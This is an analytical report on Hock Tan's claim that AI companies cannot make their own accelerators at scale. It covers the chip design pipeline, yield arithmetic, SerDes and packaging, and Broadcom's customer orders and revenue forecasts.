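# Hock Tan's claim that AI companies cannot build their own chips at scale

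## What did Hock Tan claim about AI companies making their own chips?

On 4 March 2026, Hock Tan, chief executive of Broadcom, told investors that AI companies designing chips without a partner such as Broadcom would not be serious competition "for many years to come". Broadcom is an American chip and software company that helps AI companies develop their own AI accelerators, the chips that do the arithmetic of training or running AI models. The simplest option for an AI company is to buy accelerators, the best known of which are Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs). The largest buyers now also want chips designed for their own models, and investors disagree about how much outside help they need to make them.

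A company that buys from Nvidia gets the same finished product its rivals can buy and has to fit its models to it. A company that wants a more specialized chip can hire a design partner such as Broadcom, Marvell or MediaTek. The customer decides what the chip should compute and how its main parts fit together. The partner turns that plan into something a factory can make, and usually delivers the finished chips as well. Broadcom calls an accelerator custom-made for one customer an XPU. A foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs, does the manufacturing. The largest foundry is TSMC in Taiwan, and Jon Peddie Research's *Broadcom's $100B custom silicon bet* describes Broadcom as designing accelerators jointly with its customers and then coordinating their fabrication at TSMC.

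Broadcom's customers for XPUs include AI labs and hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centres, such as Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. They divide the work with Broadcom in different ways, which the announcements describe only roughly. OpenAI (2025) announced that it would design its accelerators and develop the surrounding systems with Broadcom. When Meta (2026) extended its arrangement, Mark Zuckerberg described a partnership "across chip design, packaging, and networking", which sounds like a larger role for Broadcom.

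The remaining route is customer-owned tooling, or COT. The "tooling" is the set of masks, the patterned plates a foundry uses to print circuits onto silicon. Under COT, the customer does the whole design itself, owns the masks and deals directly with the foundry. It no longer pays a company in between, but it also loses that company's experience.

Both of these routes produce what people call a company's "own chip", which causes a lot of confusion about Tan's remarks. Google's TPU is Google's own accelerator, for example, but Google develops it with Broadcom. Tan uses the phrase just as loosely. AlphaStreet's *Broadcom Inc (AVGO) Q4 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025) records him saying on Broadcom's December 2025 call that two customers preferred to "control their own destiny" rather than use TPUs, meaning that they were creating their own accelerators with Broadcom's help.

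### The exchange of 4 March 2026

That day, Tan projected more than $100 billion of AI chip revenue for Broadcom in 2027 and, as Jon Peddie Research reported, based the forecast on six customers. With so few buyers, if even one learned to do without Broadcom, revenue would fall noticeably short.

Harlan Sur, an analyst at J.P. Morgan, asked about this and supplied much of the answer in his question. He called the COT efforts "science projects", said they had at least 2x less performance, and put Broadcom 12 to 18 months ahead. These figures were Sur's own, and testing them would require comparing actual chips.

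Tan gave three reasons for agreeing. The first was Broadcom's technology. He cited its design team, the SerDes (circuits that send data into and out of a chip at very high speed), the advanced packaging that joins processors and memory into one unit, and the networking that connects thousands of chips. A newcomer would have to match all of these at once, because a fast processor is of little use if data cannot reach it.

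Tan also argued that a developer of large language models needs chips that can compete with "not just Nvidia but all the other LLM platform players", as quoted in CRN's *Broadcom CEO Explains $100B Chip Vision, Nvidia, VMware And Supply Chain Success*. A chip that is merely good enough will not do, he said, so the developer needs "the best partner in silicon", and he put Broadcom far ahead of other candidates. This is his most interesting argument and perhaps his weakest. The standard rises as rivals improve, so an in-house chip could get better every year and still fall short. The argument also treats performance as decisive, though a slower chip might be worth having if it were cheap enough. Tan knows that price matters. Six months later, he told investors that an XPU costs less than half as much as a GPU.

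His last reason was speed of production. "Anybody can design a chip in a lab that works well," he said. "Can you produce 100,000 of those chips quickly?" He also asked whether the customer could do so at yields (the share of manufactured chips that work) it can afford. According to CRN, he concluded, "We do not see too many players in the world that can do that."

Some summaries of the report in The Register, a technology news site, end Tan's quotation differently, with a sentence about hyperscalers being unable to overcome the challenge. The transcript of the call has no such sentence. "Not too many" producers is a weaker claim than none, and it allows that a hyperscaler could be among them. Tan weakened the claim further by adding that competition from COT "will come eventually". He named no company in this answer, so it does not show whether he thought Google, for example, was closer to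 managing alone than OpenAI.

Some headlines shortened this to a claim that AI companies "can't make their own silicon". Techzine's *AI companies currently dependent on external chipmakers* was more careful and reported that they cannot develop and produce their own chips at scale "for now". But it still combined designing chips with producing them, which Tan had separated, and it turned his forecast about competition into a statement about ability. The blunter headlines also conflict with Broadcom's business, which is helping AI companies make their own silicon.

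### Three readings of the claim

At least three different claims are in play, and the same evidence can tell against one and leave another untouched.

1. The design reading: AI companies cannot design competitive chips.
2. The production reading: they cannot mass-produce chips without a design partner.
3. The business reading: COT will not take meaningful business from Broadcom for years.

Tan plainly asserted the business reading. He came close to asserting the production reading, but went only as far as "not too many players". His position on design is less clear. He granted that anyone can design a working chip, but said that a chip able to beat Nvidia's requires the best partner, which is a conditional version of the design reading.

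If an AI company designed an accelerator that was competitive with Nvidia's current products on real workloads, that would count against the design reading. Chips from the partner route are partial evidence against it. Tan said in September 2026 that OpenAI's first accelerator, Jalapeño, outperforms Nvidia's Grace Blackwell at running models. If so, OpenAI can contribute to a competitive design, but Broadcom contributed too, and outsiders can hardly tell how much of the result is due to each company. A competitive chip made under COT would be the clearest counterexample.

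The production reading would be refuted by a single AI company that took an advanced accelerator from design to volume manufacture without a design partner. Tan's figure of 100,000 chips is a reasonable threshold for volume. A chip that MediaTek or Marvell helped bring to production would not count, since the customer would only have exchanged one partner for another. Licensing a ready-made circuit block from a supplier is a borderline case, but it seems fair to allow it if the customer does the rest of the work. Tan's further condition, affordable yield, is harder to check from outside than volumes and delivery dates because companies seldom publish their yields.

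The business reading would fail if one of Broadcom's customers moved a large part of its accelerator orders to COT. Broadcom's share of each customer's chips is a better test of this than its rising revenue, because in a market growing this fast it could lose share to its own customers and still report record revenue every quarter. Nine months without such a move confirm very little about the "many years" claim, since a chip programme itself takes years, though a large move could refute the claim at any time.

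The business reading could also be true while the other two are false. A company may be able to make its chips alone but decide that its engineers are more useful elsewhere. If a customer gave its orders to MediaTek, the business reading would still hold, because MediaTek's work is not COT, but nobody could then say that the customer needed Broadcom in particular.

### What Tan said before and after March

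Tan had been more dismissive when asked about this three months earlier. On 11 December 2025, Vivek Arya of Bank of America mentioned an "emerging debate about customer-owned tooling" and asked how Broadcom's share at its largest customer would change over the next year or two. Tan advised Arya not to take what he heard "as gospel". He said AI developers had good reasons to want custom accelerators, because they can tune only the software on a general-purpose GPU, while a custom chip lets them build their requirements into the hardware. But he said this did not mean they would all do the work themselves, since chip technology keeps changing, Nvidia is not slowing down, and language model developers have to choose where to put their resources. He called customer tooling "an overblown hypothesis" which "frankly, I don't think will happen". He gave no figure for Broadcom's future share.

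(AlphaStreet's transcript runs this answer on under Arya's name, which makes it look like an analyst's opinion. StatementDog's *博通 (AVGO) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, a transcript from a Taiwanese investment site, gives it to Tan.)

This argument about priorities supports the business reading and doesn't depend on the production reading, since it would apply equally to a company that had all the necessary skills. The December remarks also drew the opposite doubt. Constellation Research's *Broadcom CEO comments highlight build vs. buy AI debate* observed that companies tend to build their own equipment while a market is young, and questioned whether demand for custom chips would last. If it didn't, Broadcom would lose XPU orders to makers of standard chips rather than to COT.

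Between December and March, Tan moved from "I don't think will happen" to "will come eventually". He may only have been speaking more loosely, but if he meant it literally, he conceded that COT will arrive, and the dispute is now about when.

He has not returned to the subject on an earnings call since. In June 2026, Blayne Curtis of Jefferies asked about a related concern, Broadcom's share of Google's chips under a new long-term agreement. Tan replied that Broadcom would like to win every design, but "we fully expect that there'll be some diversity of sources", according to MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*. He did not say whether the other sources would be rival partners or Google's own engineers.

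By September Tan was talking about rival partners. He listed Broadcom's strengths in SerDes, memory integration, packaging and speed to production, and called them "very deep moats for any competitor to cross", according to StatementDog's *博通 (AVGO) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿*. He named MediaTek, which works on another version of Google's TPU. He said Broadcom was already shipping its version, the 8i, ahead of MediaTek's 8t, although work on the 8t had begun earlier. These are two different chips and the comparison is Broadcom's own, so it is better evidence of whom Tan was worried about than of how far ahead Broadcom was. No analyst asked about COT on either call, but this shows little, and supply, power and financing took up much of the time. Broadcom plans to report its next results on 9 December 2026.

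### What Tan stands to gain

Tan sells the service he describes as indispensable, and it now makes up a large share of Broadcom's business. In the quarter it reported in September, AI chips brought in $16.7 billion, or 56% of revenue. XPUs made up 73% of that AI chip revenue, so custom accelerators accounted for roughly two-fifths of the company's total sales. "I'm so glad we have only six customers to deal with," Tan said on the call. He was talking about the difficulty of coordinating supplies, but having so few customers also makes COT a threat to Broadcom. A customer that left might still buy other Broadcom products. Charlie Kawwas, who runs the company's chip division, said that companies that do not use its XPUs still buy its network switches.

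Tan's pay depends on AI revenue too. According to a company filing, Broadcom's independent directors granted him a share award on 3 September 2025 that vests only if the company meets AI revenue targets between the start of fiscal 2028 and the end of fiscal 2030. The targets apply to Broadcom's highest AI revenue over four consecutive quarters in that period. The target award is 610,521 shares, and The Star's *Broadcom CEO set for payout* (2025) reported that he earns it at $90 billion. Under Broadcom's published terms, the award doubles at $105 billion and triples, to about 1.83 million shares, at $120 billion or more. He gets nothing below $60 billion, according to Barchart's *Broadcom Is Tying CEO Compensation to AI Revenue*. The board said in Broadcom's 2026 proxy statement that it made the award to keep him in charge through fiscal 2030.

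So he has a direct financial reason to want customers to stay, and to want investors to believe that they will. The award may influence him less than its size suggests. Broadcom now expects about $230 billion of AI revenue in fiscal 2028. If the award counts that revenue in the same way, Tan would pass the highest threshold in the award's first year, and COT would have to eliminate nearly half of the forecast revenue before he lost any shares. His existing stake is more exposed, because the share price can fall as soon as investors begin to expect a customer to leave, well before any order goes elsewhere. Simply Wall St's *Broadcom Management* valued the shares he held directly at about $336 million in the spring of 2025.

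## What does it take to get from a chip design to mass production?

Analysts consider 18 to 24 months fast for taking a leading accelerator from concept to tape-out, when the designers send the finished design to the foundry, according to Futurum's *Jalapeño in Nine Months*. Getting the chip to work in large numbers at an acceptable cost can then take just as long. Hock Tan was asking mostly about this second stage when he questioned whether an AI company could produce 100,000 chips quickly.

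### From architecture to tape-out

Engineers start with the architecture, deciding which calculations the chip should do fastest, how much memory it needs and how its parts exchange data. AI companies are well placed to do this because they know what their models require. Logic designers then describe the chip's behaviour precisely in a specialized programming language, specifying how data moves between circuits on each tick of the clock. To save time, they can add ready-made blocks from other companies, according to *VeriLoC* (2025), a paper on predicting the quality of chip designs. In an accelerator, such blocks can include the SerDes and the interface to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory beside the processor.

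Verification means checking that the logic does what the architects intended. Engineers simulate the design, feed it test inputs and compare the results with a reference model. Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study*, a survey of 604 people working on chip projects, found that verification takes roughly half of project time and that most of their projects were behind schedule. Simulation is far slower than a real chip, so a team can try only a tiny fraction of the situations the chip will meet. Many teams also load parts of the design onto reprogrammable chips so they can run real software on those parts before paying for manufacture.

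Physical design turns the logic into a layout. Software converts the description of the logic into a list of gates and connections, and engineers place the circuits and wire them. Each signal has to arrive within a set number of clock ticks, often one, lasting less than a billionth of a second. Moving a block to fix one late signal can delay another, so engineers repeat the placing and wiring many times. Other engineers design the package at the same time, because the position of the memory stacks determines where on the die the memory connections have to go.

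Before tape-out, the team checks that the layout follows the foundry's manufacturing rules and still matches the logic, and analyses its timing and power supply, according to *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026). Changes become expensive after tape-out. Nilesh Jasani, a fund manager, writes in Asia Times that tape-out commits the design to one manufacturing process at one foundry, and usually to one packaging method, and that moving it elsewhere takes months of rework. A company that loses its place in the foundry's queue therefore cannot quickly move its chip to another foundry.

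None of these steps is secret. *Bringing Chip Tapeout Into University Education* (2026) describes a course that takes students through the main phases of industrial chip development, up to testing the finished silicon. Their chips are far simpler than an AI accelerator, but the course supports Tan's remark that anybody can design a chip that works in a lab.

### From first silicon to volume

When the first chips come back from the foundry, engineers check the power, clock and reset signals, then connect debugging equipment and run software. Faults are harder to find than before manufacture because engineers can inspect any signal in a simulation but only a few inside a finished chip. *SynFuzz* (2025), a paper on catching errors introduced by design software, therefore describes testing at this stage as more complex and costly.

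Engineers can work around some faults in software, but others require a respin, a corrected version of the chip. In September 2026, Tan said a respin at the leading edge takes about $30 million and six months. For a company that orders chips by the gigawatt, the delay matters far more than the money. According to StatementDog, Tan said on Broadcom's September call that an AI lab could earn $30 billion a year from each gigawatt of compute. At that rate, delaying one gigawatt by six months would cost the lab up to $15 billion in sales, or 500 times the direct cost of the respin. The real loss would probably be smaller, since the lab could fill some of the space with Nvidia's chips in the meantime.

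Respins are also normal. In Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), only 5% of respondents who work on non-reprogrammable chips reported success with their first silicon, down from 14.4% in 2024. Harry Foster, who wrote the 2024 study, argued in Siemens' *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies* that the decline was especially sharp among companies that used to buy chips and now design their own, including hyperscalers. This supports Tan's case, but the evidence is rough. Siemens sells verification software, and only 320 participants worked on such chips, so 5% is about 16 people. Some of the companies new to chip design that struggled presumably also had design partners.

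Tan claims a much better record for Broadcom. He said in September that it had consistently taken Google's TPUs from definition to production without respins. (The English transcript has "resmits", but the Chinese translation beside it makes the meaning clear.) If he is right, a customer that leaves Broadcom should expect to lose at least six months on its first chip, because an ordinary first attempt needs a respin.

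Companies sometimes revise a chip to improve it rather than to fix a fault. In *OpenAI Jalapeño*, written for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) reported that a revised Jalapeño was already in the factory in August 2026 and would do about 25% more work per watt than the first. They dated the original tape-out to November 2025 and expected most of the production at the end of 2027, about two years later, even though OpenAI had Broadcom's help. Nvidia had taped out its Rubin accelerator only a month before OpenAI and was already starting to ship systems to customers in August 2026. The revision may explain part of the difference, but Nvidia gained its lead after tape-out, in the steps where experience and advance orders matter most.

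In those later steps, the foundry and the designers look for the most common causes of failure and adjust the process or the design to raise the yield. Other teams prepare the boards, racks, cooling and software. Someone also has to order wafers, memory and package parts months ahead and in matching quantities, because a shortage of any one delays the finished product.

### Who does the work

The table shows the usual division of labour with a design partner and under customer-owned tooling (COT). Contracts vary, especially over logic design.

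| Step | With a design partner | Under COT |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Customer | Customer |
| Logic design | Customer, often with the partner | Customer |
| Verification | Customer and partner | Customer |
| SerDes, memory interfaces | Partner supplies or licenses them | Customer licenses or designs them |
| Physical design | Partner | Customer |
| Package design | Partner, with the foundry | Customer, with the foundry |
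| Tape-out and masks | Partner | Customer |
| First silicon and debugging | Customer and partner | Customer |
| Respin | Partner carries it out | Customer carries it out |
| Yield improvement | Foundry and partner | Foundry and customer |
| Volume production | Foundry manufactures; partner orders and delivers | Foundry manufactures; customer orders and coordinates |

TSMC makes the chips for all five big hyperscaler programmes, according to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026), so a customer that left Broadcom could keep the same foundry. But it would have to replace the engineering and coordination that Broadcom does between the architecture and the delivery of finished chips.

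It could also replace only part of that. Bajarin (2026), in *Custom ASIC Is No Longer One Market*, sorts the partners into five kinds by how much of the work they take on. Broadcom sells the broadest service, covering the processor, packaging and networking. Companies such as Alchip and GUC, both Taiwanese, offer a narrower service that concentrates on physical design, packaging and dealings with the foundry. SemiWiki's *Cloud giants’ shift to ASICs for cost/performance efficiency makes production excellence*, which reads like Alchip's own marketing, describes a service running from physical design through to sustained high-volume production, including logistics and inventory.

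Bajarin estimates that the blended margins of these businesses range from the teens, for companies that mainly handle physical design and production, to the mid-50s in percent for the full service. This range suggests that many firms can lay out a chip and manage its production, and that customers pay Broadcom's prices for something fewer firms can provide. A customer that hired Alchip would still have a partner, but that partner would be much cheaper and easier to replace.

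### What yield does to 100,000 chips

A simple model shows why Tan's condition of affordable yield matters so much for large chips. Foundries print chips on round silicon wafers 300 mm across, and a wafer has room for about 64 dies of 800 mm², close to the largest size that standard equipment can print in one piece. Tiny defects land on the wafer at random. If a single defect ruins a die, the share that works is

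yield = exp(−area × defect density)

For a die of 8 cm² and a defect density of 0.1 per cm², the yield is exp(−0.8), or about 45%. Each wafer then gives about 29 good dies, so 100,000 good dies take about 3,500 wafers. At 0.2 defects per cm², the yield drops to 20% and the same order takes about 7,700 wafers. The increase is proportionally greater for larger dies.

Real accelerators do better, because their designers include more cores than the chip needs and switch off the faulty ones. Shan and colleagues report that Jalapeño has this kind of repair in both its cores and memory channels. To see how much it can help, suppose cores fill three-quarters of the die and the chip can tolerate two defects there, but any defect in the remaining quarter ruins it.

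| Defects per cm² | Yield without spare cores | Wafers for 100,000 chips | Yield with spare cores | Wafers for 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 45% | 3,500 | 80% | 2,000 |
| 0.2 | 20% | 7,700 | 59% | 2,650 |

In this example, spare cores reduce the number of wafers needed by more than two-fifths at the lower defect rate and by about two-thirds at the higher rate. A good chip design, such as one with spare cores, can therefore make up for a mediocre manufacturing process.

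This matters for Tan's argument because different companies control the two numbers in the formula. The foundry mainly determines the defect density and improves it with every wafer it processes for any customer, so a COT customer of TSMC would benefit too. The designers control the area and the spare cores. They can also lose yield in ways the formula leaves out, for example if many chips work but run too slowly or use too much power. Broadcom's experience could help with all of these design problems, but the foundry's work isn't an advantage specific to Broadcom.

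### How big is an order of 100,000?

AI companies announce their orders in gigawatts, so they are hard to compare with Tan's figure. Shan and colleagues describe a Jalapeño system of 128 chips that draws about 160 kilowatts, including the computers that control it. That is about 1.25 kilowatts per chip, so one gigawatt would run about 800,000 chips before cooling and other overheads. If those overheads took a fifth of the site's electricity, it would run about 640,000. The conversion is only a rough guide for TPUs or Meta's chips, which draw different amounts of power.

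By this measure, 100,000 chips amount to an eighth of a gigawatt. Tan said in September that OpenAI planned to deploy 1.3 gigawatts of Jalapeño in 2027, which is about a million chips. Anthropic's planned order for that year is almost four times as large in gigawatts. Tan's threshold is therefore modest, because a company could meet it with its first COT chip and still be unable to replace a tenth of what it buys through Broadcom.

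At 0.1 defects per cm² and with the spare cores assumed above, making a million chips takes about 20,000 wafers. Doubling the defect rate adds another 6,500, which the customer may not be able to buy at any price during a shortage.

### SerDes, packaging and networking

The three technologies Tan named in March all move data, but each is difficult for its own reasons.

A SerDes takes data from many slow wires inside a chip and sends it out over a few fast connections, called lanes. Another SerDes at the far end reverses the process. The current generation, sold as "224G", sends up to 224 billion bits per second down each lane. Each pulse has one of four voltage levels, so it carries two bits, and it lasts about nine trillionths of a second. A one-metre copper cable holds more than 500 pulses at once. The pulses arrive weak, blurred, and mixed with echoes and interference from neighbouring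 wires, but the receiver still has to tell the four levels apart.

Doubling the speed makes all of these problems worse at once. Synopsys, an American company that sells chip-design software and ready-made circuit blocks, estimates that a 224G SerDes must be about five times as complex as the previous 112G generation to perform similarly. These circuits also depend on the exact electrical behaviour of the transistors, so engineers have to adapt them to each new manufacturing process and prove them on test chips. This work is slow and specialized, and few AI companies have had reason to learn it.

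AI companies can, however, license a finished SerDes design. Synopsys and Cadence both license 224G blocks, and Cadence advertises its version as "silicon-proven", meaning that it has already worked in a manufactured chip. Cadence's *How 224G SerDes Unifies Today’s AI Fabrics* (2026) presents reusing such a block as a way to reduce the risk to a customer's schedule. Companies that compete with Broadcom as design partners also have the technology. In 2026, Marvell demonstrated a 224G SerDes that drove signals through a copper link long enough to cross a rack. TrendForce (2026), a Taiwanese market research firm, judged that Marvell was ahead of Broadcom in bringing out SerDes for PCIe, the standard connection between an accelerator and its host computer, and that MediaTek had become a strong contender at 200G. A large enough company can even buy a SerDes specialist. According to chippub, Qualcomm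 agreed in 2025 to pay about $2.4 billion for Alphawave, which licenses SerDes designs.

Most of these descriptions come from sellers, and a good demonstration doesn't guarantee good results in a customer's accelerator. Broadcom's SerDes may well be the best. A customer without it might get slower links or use more power on them, which would matter if its chip had to beat Nvidia's. That is a reason to prefer Broadcom, but it doesn't make Broadcom necessary.

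Designers can also keep the SerDes off the main processor. Jalapeño's sit on a small separate die, made on a slightly different process, and the package joins the two. In principle, a company can then design its own processor and get the input and output die from someone else.

It also makes the packaging more important. In an advanced package, such as one made with TSMC's CoWoS process, the processor and memory stacks sit side by side on a base with extremely fine wiring. The parts heat up and expand at different rates, which can warp the package or break connections, and a fault found after assembly can waste every good part in it. Suppose a package holds 12 memory stacks and each one attaches correctly 99% of the time. Then all 12 attach correctly in only 89% of packages, and each failure may waste an expensive processor.

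Broadcom's newest platform stacks processor dies face to face as well as placing parts side by side, with room for more than 6,000 mm² of silicon and up to 12 memory stacks in one device. Futurum reported that this gives about seven times as many connections between stacked dies as the older arrangement and cuts the power those connections use by a factor of ten. Production shipments began in February 2026. A COT customer would struggle to reproduce this quickly but may not need to, since Jalapeño has a single large processor die and TSMC offers its own packaging processes to any customer that can get capacity. Marvell also lists advanced packaging among the technologies it offers for custom chips.

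Networking is hard because the accelerators in a cluster work on the same model and keep exchanging partial results, so one late message can leave hundreds of chips waiting. In the Jalapeño system, each of the 128 chips in a rack can send 4.8 terabits per second to the others. The total, 614 terabits per second, equals the combined capacity of the six Broadcom switch chips that connect them. Each rack needs more than 8,000 pairs of copper wires, and more links join 16 racks so that 2,048 chips can work as one machine. The chips, switches, cables and software have to work together, and engineers can't fully test that until they have built a large system.

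Even so, networking is the weakest of the three reasons to hire Broadcom for the accelerator, because Broadcom also sells its switches separately and Synopsys licenses design blocks for UALink and Ultra Ethernet, two industry standards for connecting accelerators. A company that moved its chip to COT and kept buying the switches would still depend on Broadcom as a supplier, but no longer as a design partner.

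### Knowledge, staffing and purchasing power

Of the obstacles Tan raised, the SerDes is the clearest case of knowledge that AI companies lack, but it is also the easiest to get around because several companies license finished designs. Packaging is harder to buy separately. Each package has to suit a particular chip, so a licence covers less of the work, although the foundry contributes a good deal of expertise. The hyperscalers already run some of the largest clusters in the world, and may know more about their own networking needs than any supplier does.

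Verification and physical design are mainly a staffing problem. The methods are public, the software can be bought, and the low margins of partners that offer only a narrow range of services suggest that the skills are not rare. But a COT customer needs a large, experienced team all at once, and then needs enough new chips to keep that team busy. Broadcom can move its engineers among six customers as their projects reach different stages.

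A company can't license the experience that prevents respins and lost yield. It can hire people who have that experience, as OpenAI and others have done, but the team still has to learn how its own design behaves in the factory. This is the strongest part of Tan's case, and it gives some support to his phrase "many years". If a generation takes about two years to reach tape-out and another one or two to reach volume, a team that needs two generations to become reliable will take six to eight years, or perhaps four or five if it starts the second chip before finishing the first. The same reasoning weakens his case for companies that began long ago. Google has been making TPUs for more than a decade, so inexperience can hardly be why it stays with Broadcom.

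How quickly a company can go from a working chip to a million chips depends on its purchasing power. The largest hyperscalers can afford whatever Broadcom can, and TSMC already manufactures for them. AI labs that depend on outside finance are in a weaker position. Money helps either group only if the wafers, packaging capacity and memory are still for sale, and a company with a finished design may find that Broadcom or Nvidia reserved them a year or two earlier.

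## What do the multi-year orders show about dependence on Broadcom?

Hock Tan's second argument in March was that Broadcom's six XPU customers share their plans with it two to four years ahead, and that Broadcom had used those plans to secure the supplies it would need from 2026 through 2028. He added that the customers regard their own chips as strategic and the GPUs they rent as optional, which would make XPU orders the last thing they cut. On this view, a customer that left Broadcom would lose its design partner and its place in several supply queues.

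The sales figures give the argument some support. Broadcom's AI chip revenue was $8.4 billion in the first quarter of its 2026 fiscal year, $10.8 billion in the second and $16.7 billion in the third. According to StatementDog, Tan forecast $21.7 billion for the fourth, which would bring the year to about $58 billion. Broadcom has not yet reported the fourth-quarter figure, but its forecast for the third quarter was close. In June, Broadcom (2026) predicted total revenue of about $29.4 billion, and it took in $29.6 billion.

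By September, Tan had also raised his March forecast for fiscal 2027 (November 2026 to October 2027) from more than $100 billion to about $115 billion. He expected the figure to double to $230 billion in fiscal 2028.

New orders exceeded $30 billion in the quarter Broadcom reported in June, almost three times that quarter's AI revenue. Futurum Group's *Broadcom Q2 FY 2026* took the gap as a sign that customers now plan much further ahead than chip buyers normally do. That fits Tan's account, but buyers also order early when they fear a shortage, and some order more than they end up needing.

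### What Broadcom has reserved

Tan's list of scarce supplies has four main items. Leading-edge wafers are silicon wafers that a foundry processes on its most advanced production lines. HBM, the stacked memory beside the processor, comes from only three large manufacturers. A substrate is the small, many-layered board under a chip package, which connects the package to the main circuit board. T-glass is a glass cloth inside the substrate that barely expands when heated, which helps keep a large package from warping.

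Substrates have been so scarce that Broadcom is building its own factory for them in Singapore. Tan said in September that the factory would start operating in fiscal 2027 and relieve a key part of the shortage.

Broadcom's accounts support Tan's claim to have secured supplies. Its *Form 10-Q* (2026), the quarterly report to the US securities regulator for the three months to 3 May, lists $128.1 billion of unconditional purchase commitments, mainly for inventory. Almost all of this falls in fiscal 2027 ($55.2 billion) and fiscal 2028 ($72.9 billion). The total excludes commitments that Broadcom could cancel without penalty.

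Whether this is enough for the revenue Tan forecasts depends on how much Broadcom spends on production per dollar of revenue. Its whole chip division spent about 33 cents in the third quarter. XPUs probably cost more per dollar of revenue, because they contain a lot of memory that Broadcom has to buy from others. The table shows results for both 33 cents and 50 cents, with the simplifying assumption that all the purchases go into AI chips.

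| Fiscal year | Purchase commitments in May 2026 | Revenue they could support at 33 cents | At 50 cents | Tan's AI revenue outlook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $55.2 billion | $167 billion | $110 billion | $115 billion |
| 2028 | $72.9 billion | $221 billion | $146 billion | $230 billion |

So Broadcom had already committed to roughly what it needs for 2027, but may have committed to well under what it needs for 2028, depending on the true cost. Tan said in September that Broadcom had secured supply for both years. It may have signed more contracts over the summer, or he may be counting promises less binding than these commitments.

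Broadcom's supply reservations look like a strong reason for customers not to leave suddenly, but a weaker one if they have two or three years to prepare. A customer that left tomorrow would have trouble finding the same parts for 2027. But Broadcom reserved those parts based on its customers' own forecasts, and a hyperscaler could take the same forecasts to TSMC and the memory makers, which would presumably rather sell to the company that has the demand than to a middleman that has just lost it. Customers also do some of this buying already. Tan noted that AI servers need ordinary system memory as well as HBM, and that customers often have to find the system memory themselves.

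### Orders by customer

Broadcom doesn't publish an order book. Tan describes each customer's plans on earnings calls, usually in gigawatts, and doesn't separate firm orders from intentions. The table compares his March statements about 2027 with his September statements about all three years.

| Customer | March 2026 call: 2027 | September 2026 call: 2026 | September call: 2027 | September call: 2028 |
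|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Stronger demand, no figure | No gigawatt figure | Tens of billions of dollars of TPUs a year, for several years | Same agreement |
| Anthropic | More than 3 GW | 1 GW | 5 GW | 10 GW |
| OpenAI | More than 1 GW | First shipments | 1.3 GW | More than 5 GW |
| Meta | Multiple gigawatts in 2027 and beyond | Shipments under way | 3 GW in total through 2028 | Included in the 3 GW |
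| Two unnamed customers | More than double 2026 | No figure | No figure | No figure |

The main news in June was a plan to finance more than 20 gigawatts for AI labs, including Anthropic and OpenAI, through 2028. This is consistent with the table, where those two companies' figures for the three years total a little over 22 gigawatts.

On the September call, Bernstein analyst Stacy Rasgon added up the plans and got roughly 10 gigawatts for 2027 and 20 for 2028. Tan accepted a total of 30 gigawatts for the six customers. Anthropic and OpenAI account for about 21 of the 30, which leaves about 9 for Google, Meta and the two unnamed customers.

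In March, Tan also put the 2027 total at close to 10 gigawatts, including a little over 3 for Anthropic. Anthropic's figure has since risen to 5, but the total has stayed the same. Another customer's plans may have shrunk, but it seems more likely that both totals were rough estimates.

Anthropic is the biggest customer in the table, with half of the planned gigawatts in both 2027 and 2028. The chips it is taking in 2026 and 2027 are Google's TPUs. Those orders show that a finished chip can appeal to a lab that has not made its own, but they don't show whether Anthropic could design one itself.

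### Why the dollars and the gigawatts don't match

The orders are hard to convert into dollars. In March, Rasgon suggested that Broadcom earns about $20 billion per gigawatt, and Tan said this was "not far" off. At that rate, 10 gigawatts would bring in $200 billion, but Tan's outlook for 2027 was only "more than" $100 billion.

Rasgon raised it again in September. He calculated that the new outlook implied $11 billion to $12 billion per gigawatt, and mentioned that a competitor had suggested about $40 billion for its own products. Tan treated the low number as support for his claim that XPUs cost less than half as much as GPUs. A few questions later, another analyst asked how the figure would change with newer chips. Tan replied that Broadcom was seeing $20 billion to $30 billion per gigawatt and expected to stay at that level.

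Both answers can't describe the same thing, as the next table shows.

| Fiscal year | AI revenue outlook | Planned gigawatts | Revenue per planned gigawatt | Gigawatts the outlook would cover at $20–30 billion each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $115 billion | about 10 | $11.5 billion | 3.8 to 5.8 |
| 2028 | $230 billion | about 20 | $11.5 billion | 7.7 to 11.5 |

At Tan's higher price, the 6.3 gigawatts planned by Anthropic and OpenAI would cost more than Broadcom's 2027 outlook for AI revenue, which also covers chip sales to Google and Meta. The gap is probably wider, because AI revenue includes network equipment that Broadcom sells to companies that don't use its XPUs.

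Tan's own explanation was that some of the planned capacity won't be ready in time. Customers need land, electricity and a finished building before they can use the chips, and he said Broadcom had allowed for this. *Broadcom Q3 Results* (Millward, 2026) quotes him as saying, "We can ship significantly more." The gigawatts would then measure what customers want, rather than what Broadcom expects to deliver, which is reflected in the dollars. This is probably the largest part of the explanation. But Tan said he expected "somewhat less" than 30 gigawatts in the two years, and at $20 billion to $30 billion per gigawatt, the outlook covers only about 12 to 17.

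(The transcript also has Tan saying with confidence that "we won't ship $350 billion" in those two years. He had just added up his two forecasts to reach that total, so he almost certainly said or meant "will".)

A second explanation is that some customers buy only chips while others buy complete racks, but this is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's share of the gigawatts. Racks can bring Broadcom much more money per gigawatt, so an average of $11.5 billion per gigawatt could include some customers at $20 billion or more. However, Anthropic buys racks and has half the gigawatts. If its 5 gigawatts in 2027 brought in $20 billion each, they would account for $100 billion of the $115 billion outlook. That would leave $15 billion for all other customers, and Google alone is supposed to buy tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips a year.

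Timing within the year doesn't explain much of the twofold difference either. Broadcom records most product sales when it hands over the goods in Malaysia, before they reach a working data centre. When orders are doubling every year, this should raise revenue per gigawatt, because each year's sales include some chips for the next year's larger deployments. Companies may also count a gigawatt with or without the electricity used for cooling, but this could explain a difference of only perhaps a quarter.

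At $20 billion per gigawatt, 30 gigawatts would mean $600 billion of orders, but Broadcom expects $345 billion. The gap probably has two causes, which are that the plans will slip much more than "somewhat less" suggests and that prices vary widely. The dollar forecasts are therefore a safer guide than the gigawatts to how much AI companies depend on Broadcom.

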